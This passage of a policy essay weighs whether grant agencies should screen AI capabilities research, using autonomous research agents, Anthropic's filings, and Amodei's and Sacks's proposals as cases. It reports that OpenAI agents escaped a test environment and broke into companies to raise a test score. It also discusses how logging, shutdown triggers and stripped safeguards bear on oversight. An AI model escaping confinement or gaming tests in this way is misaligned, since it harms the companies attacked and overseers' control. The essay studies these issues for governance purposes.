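**Would the agency regret funding the agents if they leaked?** The team intends to publish the agents, so the agency should ask whether it would regret their publication. Anyone could copy them within hours, whereas using a stolen virus design requires laboratory skills. Whether that matters depends on what others already have. If the agents were a year behind those inside AI companies, the companies would gain nothing, although smaller groups might. If the agents were ahead, the companies with the most computing power would gain the most.

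The agents have no intrinsic safeguards, because someone who downloads a model can retrain it to ignore its restrictions. Safety advocates have long worried about such systems (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). The cost of computing would hold back a poor group, but not a large company or a rival state. The team could keep the agents on its own computers and let other researchers send them tasks, but that would help only as long as nobody broke in.

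**Do they give the United States an asymmetric advantage?** Any advantage would probably be short-lived. Amodei has written that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, according to *AI*, a newsletter post about his proposals (Parekh, 2026). If the agents escaped human control, Americans would be in as much danger as anyone else.

**Would misuse be catastrophic?** It could be, if someone used the agents to develop a system for attacking power grids or designing weapons. But the question assumes a human misuser. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Nobody had stolen the agents or told them to attack a company. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face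 prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The questions also don't cover the harm that faster progress could do. Suppose AI systems will become dangerous in 24 months at the current pace, and safety researchers need 18 months to learn to control them. The researchers will finish 6 months early. If the new agents double the pace of capabilities research alone, the systems will become dangerous in 12 months and the researchers will finish 6 months late. If the agents double the pace of safety research too, the researchers will need only 9 months and finish 3 months early.

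The result depends on whether the agents speed up capabilities research or safety research more, and the applicants probably can't tell in advance. Capabilities research may benefit more because a computer can often score its results automatically. It is harder to test whether a safety method would work on a system trying to evade it.

AI-assisted research could realistically double the pace of progress in AI capabilities. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at that point. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that on November 10 the company told regulators it had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, Anthropic had said that it didn't consider its newest model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

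### Why a safer design is hard to find

A reviewer worried about a virus study can ask the team to use a harmless relative of the virus. For a research agent, the closest equivalent is to ask for a less capable one. But the agent's ability to plan and learn from experiments makes it both useful and dangerous, so removing the danger would usually remove most of the reason to fund it.

The agency could ask for agents that work in only one field, such as battery chemistry. Such agents would be useful and much less able to improve their successors, but building them would be a different project. The agency could also ask for agents that do only safety research. But an agent that can design experiments to test whether a model is honest can probably also design experiments to test whether it is accurate.

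A more practical change would restrict how people use the agents. Anthropic has adopted a rule that for 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research to make future models more capable, though its staff may use it for safety and security work. An agency could write a similar limit into the award, lasting for the whole grant, keep the agents on controlled computers, and have an outsider read the logs. Someone would still have to classify each experiment as capabilities research or as safety and security work, and some would be both.

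The proposal is also highly replaceable, which should count against it. Companies are already automating AI research with far larger budgets, so neither funding nor refusing it would change much. The agency could decline the proposal simply because its $20 million would do more elsewhere. It might still fund a version limited to testing safety methods, which companies have less reason to share.

### Why a small grant can matter

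The size of these grants is a poor guide to their effects, because a good idea can spread far beyond the project that produced it. Suppose a $1 million university project finds a way to get the same results with 10% less computing. That would save Anthropic $500 million in one quarter on the $5.0 billion of computing it rented at short notice. The company would probably use the savings to train a stronger model. University researchers tend to publish their methods, so every other developer could do the same.

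This is the strongest reason for public and philanthropic funders to screen capabilities proposals. Screening also costs little, judging by the National Academies' estimate for DARPA. Agencies can't easily dismiss the danger as a fringe concern. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

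The argument is stronger for early ideas than for expensive engineering, which companies will do anyway. It also depends on a narrow screen, because most AI research is meant to make systems better at something. A rule that flagged every gain in capability would flag most of the field, including tools for reading medical scans. An agency could limit the closer review to a few aims, such as automating AI research, cutting the cost of training general-purpose models, or letting agents act for long periods without supervision.

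### What Anthropic told investors

Some people think grantmakers are too small to matter and that the duty to ask about harm belongs with those who have more money or power, possibly investors. American companies must describe the main risks to investors before selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed its registration statement on October 26, 2026, and had amended it three times by November 17 (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026).

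Anthropic's original filing devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages in SpaceX's filing (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Anthropic warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. It also warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Both dangers would come from success, since models that failed to improve would create neither.

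Telling investors about a danger doesn't make them good at screening for it. Securities law mainly addresses risks to their money, and someone who buys $10,000 of shares can lose only $10,000, however many people the company harms. Mowshowitz also concludes that the special shares held by Anthropic's founders will let them largely run the company indefinitely, so a shareholder who wanted it to stop would have little power.

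He also thinks the filing plays down the danger. In his reading, the business plan centers on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Investors are therefore paying for the kind of research that would worry an agency in the hypothetical proposal.

Investors don't always punish caution, however. On November 30, Anthropic said it would hold back the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its safeguards against misuse. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. This is weak evidence of what investors want, because the company made several announcements that day and investors may have expected the delay to be short.

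### Companies slowing down by themselves

Companies know their own systems best and can change their plans within days. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, said in September that developers were responsible for making their technology safe. He thought public fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Later that month, the leading laboratories signed a voluntary agreement at the White House to police themselves.

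Anthropic has since postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and begun moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. The postponement is some evidence against Mowshowitz's conclusion, drawn from the filing a month earlier, that Anthropic would not slow down by itself. But Amodei called these steps experiments, so the company could reverse them. The 14-day wait is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require.

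Competition makes voluntary restraint hard to sustain. Every laboratory might prefer that they all slow down, but one that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to the others. Anthropic's critics doubt that it can resist this pressure. Before the share sale, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organization accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first.

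Amodei (2026) answers the general charge in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* by arguing that a careful company at the frontier can pull others toward better practices, for example by attracting recruits who then tell its rivals why they chose it. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Open Philanthropy relied on similar reasoning when it paid for influence at OpenAI.

### Amodei's proposals and Sacks's reply

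A law could bind every company at once. In his November essay, Amodei proposed five rules for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh summarizes them:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. The government or licensed testers would examine models, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
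3. Outside evaluators would work inside the laboratories with the same access as employees, much as supervisors do at banks.
4. Companies would wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. Companies could not train or release models above certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The first two rules would work much like a funder's screen, because someone would have to look for harm before the work began and could refuse to let it start. Unlike a funder's refusal, a legal block would also stop the company from doing the work in the same country with other money.

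The fourth rule might delay progress by less than the total waiting time, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait. Over four generations of models, that total would be 360 days with a 90-day wait and 56 days with a 14-day wait.

Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would use regulation to keep out smaller competitors. VandeHei and Allen quote his reason, which is that the rules impose fixed costs that large laboratories can afford but makers of small custom models can't. If complying cost $20 million a year, Anthropic would pay about 0.03% of its annual sales, estimated from its latest quarter, while a start-up with sales of $100 million would pay 20%.

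Limiting the requirements to companies near the frontier, as Amodei proposes, answers much of this objection because most makers of small models would be exempt. But a start-up trying to reach the frontier would still face the costs just as it began to compete. The limit would also exempt small models that people can download and strip of their safeguards. Lawmakers could reduce the burden by funding the testing, which would be a sensible use of public money.

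Anthropic has also suggested how much harm should justify blocking a model. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* reports that a confidential draft, which Politico obtained in October, would let the government block only models that threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The July 2026 biology policy has no such figure. Numbers would make a screen more predictable, but reviewers would still have to estimate how likely a model is to do that much harm.

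OpenAI co-founders Altman and Greg Brockman made a different proposal on the same day as Amodei. They argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with laboratories proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. By early December, Congress had passed none of these proposals. Democrats were more interested in AI legislation and were due to take control of both houses in January, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expected that the White House might resist it.

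### Lost benefits and foreign rivals

The main objection to any screen is that delay also harms people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a screen delayed a useful medical tool by a year, some patients would die who could have lived.

Rival countries may not wait either. Amodei opposes stopping AI development partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. If the American lead over China is 6 to 12 months, Anthropic's six-week delay would shorten it by an eighth to a quarter, assuming other American companies also waited and China didn't. Several such delays could eliminate the lead.

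Yet Amodei also thinks AI developers should slow down, because safety work needs time to catch up with capabilities. He tries to reconcile the two aims with limits on exports to China and efforts to coordinate with it on safety. His position is harder to dismiss than an opponent of the technology's would be, because his company loses money when it delays a model. He could still benefit if the rules hurt his competitors more, as Sacks suspects.

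The objection that screening helps rival countries catch up applies much less to public grants. If companies do most of the frontier work, delaying a few university projects by three months would barely affect the country's lead. The greater risk is that a slow or unpredictable review pushes more of the research into companies, where fewer outsiders can examine it. A similar shift happened to some extent when American stem cell researchers had to look for private money.

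### Paying for safety instead

A funder could avoid many of these difficulties by leaving capabilities to companies and funding safety research instead. Companies have strong reasons to make their models more capable, but they gain less from safety research that also protects their competitors' customers. Public money therefore makes more difference in safety research. The $20 million in the hypothetical proposal would not noticeably change capabilities spending, but it would increase a safety program like Open Philanthropy's $40 million call by half.

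"Pacing the Frontier" identifies tools such a funder could work on. If governments ever want to slow AI down, they will need ways to measure how fast it is advancing and to check that other companies and countries are keeping an agreement. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* argues that people must prepare these tools in advance, or they may be unable to coordinate or have to use much worse methods. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to government-led work on them. No single company has much reason to pay for tools that everyone would use, and companies shouldn't be the only ones to design the tests they would have to pass.

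This approach still requires some screening. For example, research on controlling agents may also make them reliable enough to sell more widely. In many such cases, a funder could ask for a safer design.

### Which biology rules would work for AI

An agency that decided to screen AI proposals could copy part of the July 2026 biology policy.

| Feature of the biology policy | Would it work for AI grants? |
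|---|---|
| Applicants' signed statements | Yes, if they ask about specific activities, such as using agents to train other models |
| Independent review before funding | Yes, if enough experts have no stake in AI companies |
| Random audits | Yes, since auditors could inspect code and logs |
| Duty to stop and report within 24 hours | Yes, with limits that software can monitor |
| List of prohibited outcomes | Partly, because general ability is useful as well as dangerous |
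| Exemption for purely computational work | No, because it would cover almost all AI research |
| Loss of federal funding as a penalty | For universities, but hardly for frontier companies |

The duty to stop might work better for AI than for biology. NIH had to rely on EcoHealth to report its own results, but an AI agent runs on computers that can record what it does. An agency could require the system to shut down and notify an outsider if the agent tried to reach a forbidden network. The agency would have to keep the records where the agent couldn't alter them.

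The list of outcomes is harder to copy. Officials could name a few that almost nobody wants, such as an agent that copies itself to other computers without permission or hides its actions from its supervisors. Few applicants would state these as aims, so the list would be more useful for monitoring projects than for judging proposals. But a ban on general ability would cover most of what applicants want to build. The United States Government says its biology policy prohibits research with the highest risks "without commensurate benefits", but a general research agent could have both enormous risks and enormous benefits.

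The biggest difference between biology and frontier AI is the penalty. Losing federal life-science funding would be disastrous for many university laboratories, but a company with $131 billion on hand can do without a federal grant. According to CITI Program, even the biology policy's drafters acknowledged that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research, including privately funded work, would require new legislation. Private money already pays for most frontier AI work.
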